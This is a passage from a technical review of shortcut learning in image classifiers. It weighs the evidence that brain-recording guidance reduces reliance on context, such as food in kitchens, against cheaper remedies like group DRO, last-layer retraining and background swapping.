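$\sigma$ is the model's typical error on unaltered data, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the size of the weights, using a measure that depends on the type of limit. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are about 0.80 and 0.36. When $\epsilon$ is zero, only the error matters, and the best weights use the intended features alone. As $\epsilon$ grows, it becomes more important to keep the weights small, and one way to do so is to spread them over correlated cues.

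The researchers simulated this with two intended features and three cues. When they limited the total change, models relied more on the cues as the limit rose. This happened under a limit on each feature only when the cues were on a larger scale. When the researchers then disturbed the correlation between cues and intended features, performance always dropped more in models that used the cues than in models without access to them. The proof assumes that cues and intended features are separate parts of the input, which is rarely quite true of photographs.

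### Evidence from twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on real pictures by comparing ordinary ResNets with 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were trained against attacks that limited the total change to the image, and ten against attacks that limited the change to each pixel.

On ImageNet-9, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between objects on backgrounds from their own class and objects on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten total-limit networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten pixel-limit networks did. A total-limit ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, where the researchers retrained only the final layer, all ten total-limit networks and six of the pixel-limit networks had larger gaps than their ordinary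 counterparts. Greater reliance on backgrounds is therefore well supported for total-limit adversarial training but doubtful for pixel-limit training.

The same networks also show how robustness to corruption can differ from robustness to new surroundings. Their accuracy on corrupted pictures was a roughly constant proportion of their accuracy on clean ones. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects photographed in unusual ways, their accuracy was lower than that proportion. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds and other misleading cues, since corrupted pictures keep objects on their usual backgrounds. But ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and object orientation, so the ImageNet-9 results are better evidence about context.

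In a further experiment, networks without adversarial training could use a shortcut, because their small photographs were tinted slightly red for five classes and slightly green for the other five, with some exceptions. The more consistent the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. So a shortcut can make a network more robust to adversarial attacks.

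These results show that a more robust network doesn't necessarily use the intended features. But brain guidance works differently from adversarial training, so they don't show that it increases reliance on backgrounds. Testing existing brain-guided networks on pairs of pictures like those in ImageNet-9 would be a fairly easy way to find out how brain guidance affects reliance on context.

### The direct test on rooms

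Lin and colleagues used brain recordings from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset and pictures of bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms and kitchens. In the match set, the objects that serve as shortcuts appear with the rooms as usual. In the mismatch set, those objects are absent, so the test measures the effect of a missing cue rather than a misleading one.

The researchers started with convolutional networks and transformers pretrained on ImageNet. During fine-tuning, an alignment loss moved the features of intermediate layers toward voxel patterns that were less sensitive to the shortcut objects. For a ResNet, the match–mismatch gap narrowed by 24%. Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the network's answer also shifted from single objects toward the whole room. They link this shift particularly to activity from the scene-selective areas (PPA, RSC and OPA).

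The study appeared at a workshop in January 2026, and Lin and colleagues call it a "proof-of-concept". Its abstract gives the 24% figure but neither of the accuracies behind it, so it doesn't show whether the guided ResNet got better at recognising rooms without the usual objects or just got worse at recognising rooms with them.

The abstract also doesn't give the number of pictures or training runs. If each set had 100 pictures, narrowing a 20-point gap by 24% would mean changing only about five answers. Fine-tuning the same network again with different random starting weights in its final layer might change that many.

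It gives no result for the transformers either. Saying that the gap narrowed "for ResNet" could mean that the transformers improved less or not at all, or only that the ResNet was the clearest example. A method that works only on convolutional networks would be much less useful.

The abstract also doesn't mention a control. Fine-tuning on room pictures could narrow the gap without any brain data, because a network pretrained to name objects has to learn something about rooms to do the new task. Testing this requires a ResNet fine-tuned on the same pictures without the alignment loss. A control with shuffled brain recordings is also needed, because shuffled recordings sometimes worked almost as well as real ones in the macaque studies. The 24% figure on its own is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything from scene-selective cortex.

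### How voxels could teach a network about layout

In the earlier example of 400 invented rooms, the voxel responds with 3 units to every kitchen and 0 to every other room. A network that predicts this response from food alone will be badly wrong about 35 rooms: the 20 kitchens without food and the 15 other rooms with it. Those rooms account for about 90% of its squared error, so reducing the alignment loss mostly means correcting predictions for the pictures that distinguish layout from food.

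However, the task loss has much the same effect, because the label "kitchen" is also the same with or without food. A voxel that only separated kitchens from other rooms would add no information beyond the labels. The recordings become useful when they differ between images of the same category.

Suppose another voxel responds with 4 units to wide kitchens and 2 to narrow ones. All the kitchens contain food, and the network already labels them correctly. If the network predicts the voxel's response from food alone, its best estimate is 3 units for every kitchen, which is always off by 1. To reduce this error, it needs a feature related to the width of the room, even though kitchens and food always appear together in the pictures.

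Alignment might also help the classifier by strengthening layout features, making them easier for the final layer to use even if the food feature remains. In the example with cows and camels, the model learned the grass first only because the animal was a weaker feature.

Some evidence suggests that the recordings contain suitable information. *Brain Dissection* examined the spatial preferences of networks trained on fMRI responses to natural images. The PPA and OPA favoured nearby and vertical elements, and the OPA also favoured indoor ones, while the RSC favoured distant and outdoor features. This suggests that the PPA and OPA would be better guides than the RSC for telling rooms apart. But the distance to the walls isn't enough to identify a kitchen, and the useful features may be more specific, such as a continuous worktop along one side.

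The signal is also weak. If the kitchen voxel has the average noise ceiling of 36%, a network that perfectly detected kitchens would have only a 19% lower alignment loss than one that detected food. With only a few hundred pictures, a network might reduce the loss just as much by memorising noise.

### When objects and layout occur together

The main objection to the method is the one raised earlier about pairings such as food and kitchens. If the photographs in the brain study nearly always show food in kitchens and nowhere else, a network can, by detecting food, match the activity of even a voxel that responds only to layout.

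Differences within a category weaken the objection but don't remove it, because objects can reveal those differences too. A bowl of fruit usually looks smaller in a wide kitchen than in a narrow one because the camera is further away, so a network could estimate the room's width from the fruit's apparent size. More generally, a network can predict a layout voxel from any object whose appearance varies with the layout.

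A narrower match–mismatch gap would be evidence against this happening with food, but the network might have come to rely on another object, such as the cooker. Accuracy on kitchens without food would then rise without the network having learned anything more about layout. That would still be an improvement for some purposes, because cookers are more reliable signs of a kitchen, but it wouldn't support Lin and colleagues' larger claim about layout.

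Rooms whose layout and furniture vary independently, like those in Harel, Kravitz and Baker's fMRI study, would test that claim more directly. A network that relies on layout should recognise a kitchen's arrangement of surfaces even when the room contains a bed. Recording brain responses to such rooms could also improve training, since a few hundred pictures with unusual combinations of layout and furniture may help more than thousands with the usual ones.

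### Did the test pictures influence the training?

Lin and colleagues describe their voxel patterns as "known to be less sensitive to shortcut cues", but they don't explain in the abstract how this was known. They may have relied on earlier research, which suggests that scene-selective cortex responds strongly to layout. Or they may have compared each voxel's responses to match and mismatch pictures and kept the voxels whose responses changed least.

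The second approach would require sorting pictures by whether they contain the shortcut object, at least when choosing the voxels. The paper describes the method as working "without explicit shortcut annotations", which could still be true of the fine-tuning.

Choosing voxels this way could also make the result look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 voxels all respond 1 unit more strongly when food is present, but noise gives the measured differences a standard deviation of 0.5. The 100 voxels with the lowest measured differences will average about 0.12, so they will seem almost unresponsive to food. In a new recording, the same voxels would average about 1.

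This would make the guidance less useful than the researchers had hoped, but it does not invalidate the test if they choose voxels using one set of pictures and measure accuracy on another. If they used the same pictures for both, the network could learn responses in which noise happened to cancel the effect of food on those pictures, and its gap would shrink without any change in how it handled new ones.

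If the researchers chose mismatch photographs that already lacked the usual objects, the participants may have seen those photographs in the scanner. Their responses would help separate objects from layout during training, but the researchers would need other mismatch pictures for the test. If the researchers instead edited the objects out, no recordings of the edited pictures would exist, which makes some kinds of overlap with the training data less likely. The unedited versions could still have been in the training set, though, and editing can leave traces that affect accuracy.

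### What Grad-CAM can and can't show

The maps that shifted toward the whole room come from Grad-CAM, a method for estimating which parts of a picture support a network's answer. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score for a label, such as "kitchen", would change if each feature became slightly stronger. It then uses these sensitivities as weights and adds up the maps:

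$$M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{average over positions of } \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $s$ is the score for the label, and $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the final map at that position. Setting negative values to zero hides positions that count against the label. Researchers usually scale the map so that its brightest point has the value 1 and lay it over the picture.

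These maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer of a ResNet usually divides a picture into 7 × 7 cells, and the features in each cell also depend on a wide area around it. A bright region over a worktop could be due to the worktop, the kettle on it or the cupboards above.

Scaled maps can also mislead viewers about how much each kind of evidence contributes. Suppose food adds 8 units of evidence in one cell, while the layout adds 0.2 units in each of 40 cells. Both add 8 units to the score in total. But on the scaled map, the food cell has a brightness of 1 and each layout cell has a brightness of 0.025, so a viewer would conclude that the network relied entirely on food.

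The opposite mistake is also possible. If fine-tuning made the network's features less precisely localised, evidence from the food would spread into neighbouring cells, and the map would seem to cover more of the room. A broad map can also come from many separate objects, such as a cooker, a sink and a row of mugs, and the map does not distinguish these from the spatial arrangement of the room.

Covering an object and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test than the maps of whether the network needs that object. The mismatch set is a similar test, so the change in accuracy on it is stronger evidence. The maps could still be useful support if Lin and colleagues measured how much brightness fell on objects across the whole test set, before and after guidance. A few striking examples would be much less convincing, and the abstract doesn't give the number of maps they examined.

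### Adding predicted brain responses as an input

To improve performance on out-of-distribution pictures, *NeuralOOD* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) gave the classifier predicted brain responses as an extra input instead of adding an alignment loss. It used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and kept its weights fixed. A neural predictor trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset estimated fMRI responses from DINOv2's features. New layers, trained on ImageNet, then combined these estimates with the original features to choose a label.

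| Test pictures | DINOv2 alone | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Simulated low light | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Partly masked objects | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Altered textures and styles | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier did badly on them | 53.7% | 57.0% |
| Art and other renditions | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Sketches | 53.7% | 55.4% |

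Accuracy rose on all seven sets, but none of them isolates the effect of context. The hard photographs, where the gain was largest, may include objects in odd places, but they include other difficulties too. Masking hides part of the object and leaves much of the background, so a network could do better on the masked pictures by relying more on context.

It is also uncertain whether the brain data caused the gains. The predictor calculates its responses from DINOv2's features, so it has no information about the picture that DINOv2 lacks. It can add a different arrangement of that information, learned from the recordings. But the version without brain responses scored the same as plain DINOv2, which suggests that it also lacked the new trained layers. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a version with the same layers and shuffled or random responses, which would separate the effect of the brain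 data from that of the layers.

Their other comparisons suggest that the layers mattered a lot. When the researchers simply joined the predicted responses to the image features, accuracy fell slightly below plain DINOv2's on low-light and masked pictures. On altered styles, it rose to 38.4%, above the full method's accuracy. The altered-style set has only 1,280 pictures, so the full method's gain there amounts to ten more correct answers.

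Responses from early visual areas alone produced most of the improvement. On low-light pictures, they raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and adding higher areas raised it by only another 0.1. This would be surprising if the method works by using people's knowledge of which things usually appear together. It is easier to explain if the early responses, or the extra layers, helped the network handle changes in brightness and contrast.

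The predicted responses may also be inaccurate, since Gifford and colleagues found that models trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset were less accurate on artificial images. Zhao and colleagues suspect that poor predictions limited their results on altered styles. DINOv2, which is trained without labels, may have been a good choice, because such networks explained brain responses better than networks trained with labels in Gifford and colleagues' tests on artificial images.

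### Are more brain-like networks more robust?

Researchers can also check, without training any networks on brain data, whether the existing networks that best match brain recordings are the most robust.

Such comparisons need to account for general ability, because a better network will usually do better on any set of pictures. *Effective robustness* is a network's accuracy on altered pictures beyond what its accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict. If networks that score 80% on ordinary pictures usually score 50% on altered ones, then one of these networks that scores 55% on the altered pictures has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

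*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 70 networks trained on ImageNet and compared them with fMRI responses from V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Networks that were more robust to texture changes were more similar to the early areas, whether people had viewed natural or artificial images. For the higher areas, more robust networks were more similar only when people had viewed artificial images.

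This is somewhat discouraging for guidance that uses natural photographs and higher areas, as Lin and colleagues' did. But Choksi and colleagues examined changes of texture, and the brain areas they studied did not include the PPA, RSC or OPA. A network that resembles the brain without being trained on brain activity may also differ from one that such training has made more similar. Measuring match–mismatch gaps for the same 70 networks would show whether those more similar to scene-selective cortex rely less on context.

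Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, report that networks that generalise better also predict human fMRI responses better. However, they measure generalisation as accuracy on ImageNet, and a network that uses grass to recognise cows can score very well on ImageNet. Their main analyses focus on a brain area that responds strongly to bodies, and supplementary tests cover other areas.

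Their proposed link is the *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which features vary among similar pictures. If the features lie along a line, doubling the radius around a picture doubles the number of neighbours within it, and if they lie on a flat surface, the number quadruples. Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate and more similar to the brain. But networks that were larger or trained on more data also tended to have a lower dimension, higher accuracy and greater similarity to the brain, so the correlation doesn't show that becoming more brain-like makes a network generalise better.

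Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found a negative relationship in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, which compared 135 networks with recordings from two macaques. The more accurate the networks were on ImageNet, the worse they tended to predict the cells' responses. This result may differ from Yu and colleagues' because Linsley and colleagues used only 14 pictures per monkey but recorded responses to every part of each picture, mostly in regions that respond strongly to faces.

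In those detailed recordings, the cells responded to faces, to other objects and to contextual cues associated with faces. In both highly accurate and adversarially trained networks, the units that best matched the cells responded strongly to background features. A network trained to match such cells could therefore learn some of the associations that brain guidance is meant to weaken. In a separate test, the researchers trained six networks to use the parts of pictures that people had marked as important for recognition, and these networks predicted the cells' responses better. The guidance in that test came from people's behaviour, not from brain activity, and it made the networks more similar to the brain.

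A high similarity score is also weak evidence of which features a network uses. Höfling compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. For most brain areas, several very different networks were statistically about as good as the best one. With linear prediction, which is often used with a mean squared error loss, the best networks matched a person's brain about as well as another person's brain did, or better.

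A stricter test did separate the networks. It measured how well they reproduced each brain area's pattern of similarity to all the other areas, which is much the same from person to person. All the networks reproduced this pattern less well than another person's brain did, including some that had scored highest on the ordinary measure. Networks with a low alignment loss for a single area, such as the PPA, can therefore differ in other important ways, possibly including how much they rely on food to recognise a kitchen.

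## How does brain guidance compare with other remedies for shortcuts?

Brain recordings are expensive, so it matters how well cheaper remedies work. The usual benchmark is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Researchers report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This is usually waterbirds on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

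Most remedies require some knowledge of the shortcut. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts remedies by which pictures need group labels. In the Waterbirds dataset, these labels give both the kind of bird and the kind of background. Some methods need them on every training picture, others only on the held-out pictures used for tuning, and a few don't need them.

### Training for the worst group

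Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a network can do well while getting most of the 56 awkward pictures wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst. The method is *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

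Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ for the average loss on group $g$. Jumping from one group to another can make training unstable, so the researchers give each group an importance $q_g$ that changes gradually. When the network processes a picture from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, they multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, rescale the importances to add to 1, and adjust the network in proportion to $q_g$. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the importances change. Suppose two groups start with equal importance and have losses of 0.2 and 1.5. If $\eta$ is 1, one picture from each changes their importances to 0.21 and 0.79, so the next adjustments mostly help the second group.

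With standard settings, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but made no difference on CelebA. A large network can memorise every training picture, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves little to rebalance. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this and raised the Waterbirds score to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered the score to 21.3%, because the network no longer fitted the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues also added a correction proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pictures in the group, which brought the score to 90.5%. The correction is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

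After tuning, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 63.7% with ordinary training to 91.4%, but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Showing the network all four groups equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%, so most of the improvement came from rebalancing the data. Both approaches require someone to suspect that the network relies on the background and to label the background in every training picture.

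### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network's features caused its reliance on shortcuts. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

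They discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so using it would do little to improve the new layer's accuracy. To make better use of the data, they repeat this with ten balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. A network trained on fully balanced data scored 91.9%, so a better method would have little room to show an advantage on this dataset. On ImageNet-9, retraining the last layer on objects with random backgrounds also improved accuracy on such pictures, with only a small loss on the originals.

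However, the background information stays in the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retrained networks were still susceptible to shortcuts. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), the same researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. The network recognised just 37% of malignant lesions with a patch. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 51%. Removing the features that responded mainly to the patch before retraining raised it to 56%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch was 81%, down from 92% in the original network. Some of the remaining features responded to both the lesion and the patch, so removing them would also have removed useful evidence.

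To help find out what brain guidance does, researchers could retrain the last layers of a guided and an unguided network on the same balanced set of rooms, then test both on kitchens without food. If the two do equally well, guidance probably only gave more weight to layout features the network already had, which retraining on a small set of labelled pictures could also do. If the guided network does better, the recordings may have improved the features themselves.

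### When the training data contain no exceptions

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both use pictures that break the usual pairing of object and background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) compared remedies on Waterbirds with and without such pictures.

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions |
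|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | about 92% |

When the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut, both established remedies did worse than ordinary training. The first column also shows how much group DRO depends on tuning. Its score there is nine points below the one Sagawa and colleagues reported, probably because Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training without using group labels.

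Their own method, background swapping, creates the missing exceptions by pasting birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They marked the bird on a coarse grid in 287 pictures and trained a second network to find birds in the rest. Another program fills in the hole left by each bird, and the classifier then learns from the recombined pictures. On a computer-generated set of four vehicles in four settings, the worst group scored 87% with this method, compared with 5% for group DRO and 9% for last-layer retraining.

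Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, got similar results with a method that looks more like brain guidance, because it trains a network toward a target. They paste one object onto many random backgrounds, run the pictures through a fixed copy of CLIP and average the features. The backgrounds largely cancel out, so the average mostly describes the object. They then train the network to produce that average for any picture of the object, whatever the background. When the later training data contained no exceptions, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 91.8%. A network trained on the same pasted pictures with ordinary labels reached 71.4%, so the target helped too, not just the extra pictures. On natural photographs from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher than for the original network.

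They also tried a meaningless target, similar to the random targets in the macaque studies, by replacing the averages with one arbitrary direction per class. The network still scored 90.2% on pasted pictures, but its accuracy on a real-world test fell as low as 11.7%. An arbitrary target can train a network to ignore the background, but it can also destroy features the network needs elsewhere. For recognising objects, then, the alternative to brain recordings is a meaningful target that researchers can make from pictures alone.

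Kitchens are harder because the intended feature is the room, which fills the picture, and the misleading cues are objects inside it. Keeping only the foreground would preserve the food and discard the layout. Someone could edit food out of kitchens or into bedrooms, but they would have to do the same for cookers, sinks and every other object that might serve as a cue.

### Using a small network to find easy pictures

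Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, wanted a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut. They reasoned that if a very simple network can label a picture confidently, the picture probably contains a shortcut. They first train a network with a single small convolutional layer. For each training picture $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, they then calculate

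$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. The large network's loss on that picture counts in proportion to $w_i$. If the small network is 95% sure of one picture and 55% sure of another, their weights are 0.05 and 0.45, so the second counts nine times as much.

The researchers tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. In 30% of the training pictures, they added a short coloured line or a faint pattern of noise that revealed the class. Ordinary networks did very well when the test pictures had the right clue and poorly when the clues were swapped. With the weights, accuracy was similarly high whether the clue was right, missing or swapped.

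The network has to be small for this to work. Using weights from the small network, the researchers correctly sorted about 91% of the training pictures into those with a clue and those without. Using weights from a full-sized network, they sorted only 70% correctly. Answering "no clue" every time would do just as well, because 70% of the pictures had no clue.

Those clue-free pictures also gave the large network plenty to learn from. If nearly every cow stands on grass, reducing the weight of easy pictures leaves very few at full weight. Food may also be too varied for such a small network to detect. Dagaev and colleagues didn't test natural backgrounds, but Kirichenko and colleagues list a related method, Just Train Twice, at 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. It trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Researchers still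 use group labels to tune it.

### Separating an object from its usual companions

Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, worked on pairs of things that often appear together, which is closer to the problem of food in kitchens. They tried two ways of separating an object's features from its companion's. One penalises overlap between maps of where the network finds evidence for each. The other, feature splitting, divides the network's features into two parts. Both parts learn from pictures of the object with its companion, but only the first learns from pictures of the object alone, so that part can't depend on the companion. Feature splitting needs labels for both things and at least some pictures in which they appear apart.

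Singh and colleagues reported better recognition of objects away from their usual companions, with overall performance maintained. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), gives some reason to doubt feature splitting. It reports results for 16 pairs of animal attributes, such as "long legs" and "domestic", scored by average precision, which reaches 100 when every picture with the attribute ranks above every picture without it. On pictures without the usual companion, feature splitting raised the mean score over these pairs from 21.0 to 22.6 in the original study but lowered it from 21.1 to 20.8 in the replication. Two pairs account for all of the original improvement, and neither improved in the replication. These results cover only animal attributes, so the method may still work better on everyday objects.

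### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

A photograph usually contains several cues, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. Their UrbanCars dataset pairs each kind of car with two cues, the background and an object beside the car.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains one way this can happen, using a linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a score. Suppose the animal adds 2 to the score for "cow", the background adds or subtracts 2.5, and a companion, such as a fence, adds or subtracts 1. The model is right when the score is positive.

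| Picture of a cow | No remedy | Companion ignored | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and companion | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Unusual companion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Unusual background | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Both unusual | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When the network learns to ignore the companion, it starts to misclassify cows on unusual backgrounds. It gives the background no more weight than before, but the companion had happened to offset the misleading background. A larger gap for one cue therefore doesn't always mean that the network relies on it more. Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's performance never declines as a remedy covers more cues, although other groups' performance can. A remedy doesn't need to cover every cue, as long as the intended feature outweighs the ones that remain.

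In simulations, this rule predicted the direction of 99.4% of accuracy changes, and Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks. Those networks may have interactions that the model leaves out, since *MiMu* (2025) reports that combining a strong and a weak shortcut may make a network rely less on the strong one.

A brain target could avoid the problem if it strengthened the intended feature. In the example, raising the animal's evidence from 2 to 4 adds 2 to every score in the "no remedy" column, and the classifier then gets all four pictures right. But guidance that only weakened the response to the fence would cause the same errors as any other remedy for fences. Lin and colleagues chose voxels that were less sensitive to the shortcut objects in their rooms, and this choice could have either effect. To find out which, they would need to measure the gap separately for each object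 and for the combinations.

### Asking people instead of scanning them

Researchers can also ask people directly which pictures look alike, which doesn't require a brain scanner. Shown a kitchen with food, a kitchen without food and a bathroom with food, most people would probably choose the bathroom as the odd one out. Researchers can then use that answer to train a network to group the two kitchens.

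Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used such judgements to build AligNet (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, *Nature*, 2025). They first adjusted a pretrained network, the teacher, until it reproduced people's odd-one-out choices. They then used the teacher to generate judgements for a much larger set of pictures, and trained other networks to match them. People couldn't judge every combination themselves, because even 1,000 pictures give about 166 million groups of three. The resulting networks matched people's judgements more closely and were more robust on out-of-distribution tests.

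The improvement is encouraging, but it isn't a match–mismatch result because those tests don't isolate context. Like a neural predictor, the teacher can pass on shortcuts, because it started as an ordinary pretrained network.

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks on people's judgements of which of two pictures was more like a third. This improved counting, depth estimation and the retrieval of similar pictures, among other tasks, but reduced accuracy at classifying natural images. A likely reason is that people judge similarity partly by layout, position and camera angle. Those properties help with estimating depth, but they can also make two different animals in the same field look more alike than two cows in different places. Training on such judgements could therefore make a network rely more on the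 field to classify animals, though attention to layout might help it recognise rooms.

### What would brain data add?

| Remedy | Information it needs | Evidence on context |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group label on every training picture, including exceptions | Waterbirds worst group 91.4%, but 27.6% without exceptions |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels | Waterbirds 92.9%, but 15.1% without exceptions; smaller background effect on ImageNet-9 |
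| Small network | No shortcut labels, but a suitable size for the network | Artificial clues only |
| Feature splitting | Labels for object and companion, some pictures of them apart | Gains on animal attributes didn't replicate |
| Background swapping | Rough outlines of a few hundred objects | Waterbirds about 92% without exceptions |
| Averaged-feature target | Cut-out objects and varied backgrounds | Waterbirds 91.8% without exceptions; gains on CounterAnimal |
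| Human similarity judgements | People's choices among pictures, usually a teacher network | General out-of-distribution gains; mixed effects on other tasks |
| Brain guidance | Brain recordings, usually a neural predictor | One small room study, with a 24% narrower gap for a ResNet |

The best argument for brain data is that nobody has to list the shortcuts or label them in each picture. One viewing of a photograph produces responses in thousands of voxels, while an odd-one-out judgement gives one of three answers. The recordings could include information about layout that people wouldn't think to report and that the label "kitchen" leaves out. This would be most useful for scenes, where cutting out the foreground doesn't work. Brain data has less of an advantage if researchers have to know the shortcut to choose the voxels.

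Brain guidance takes much more effort than the other remedies. The four people who completed the Natural Scenes Dataset each spent about 33 hours viewing 10,000 pictures three times, and even after averaging the three viewings, most of the variation in a typical voxel is noise. Roder and Schweighofer needed only 287 roughly marked pictures, and Zaazou and Thomas came within 3% of their full result with 50 cut-out objects. The existing recordings are easy to reuse, but only for pictures like the everyday scenes that the participants saw. Medical scans, for example, would need new recordings, possibly from people trained to read such scans.

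There is also no known case of brain guidance beating these remedies on a contextual shortcut. The abstract by Lin and colleagues doesn't mention a comparison with any of them. Researchers rarely compare their remedies with similar ones, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field. The survey also says it is still unclear how to reduce shortcuts when fine-tuning a pretrained network, as Lin and colleagues did.

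A direct comparison would take fairly little work, because the recordings already exist and retraining a last layer takes minutes. Researchers could start from the same pretrained ResNet and apply each remedy using the same room pictures, including a few kitchens without food for last-layer retraining. They could then repeat the test without those kitchens in the training set. Brain guidance has the most to offer in this second test, because last-layer retraining would have no exceptions to learn from. But brain guidance would still have to do better than a target built from human judgements or edited pictures.
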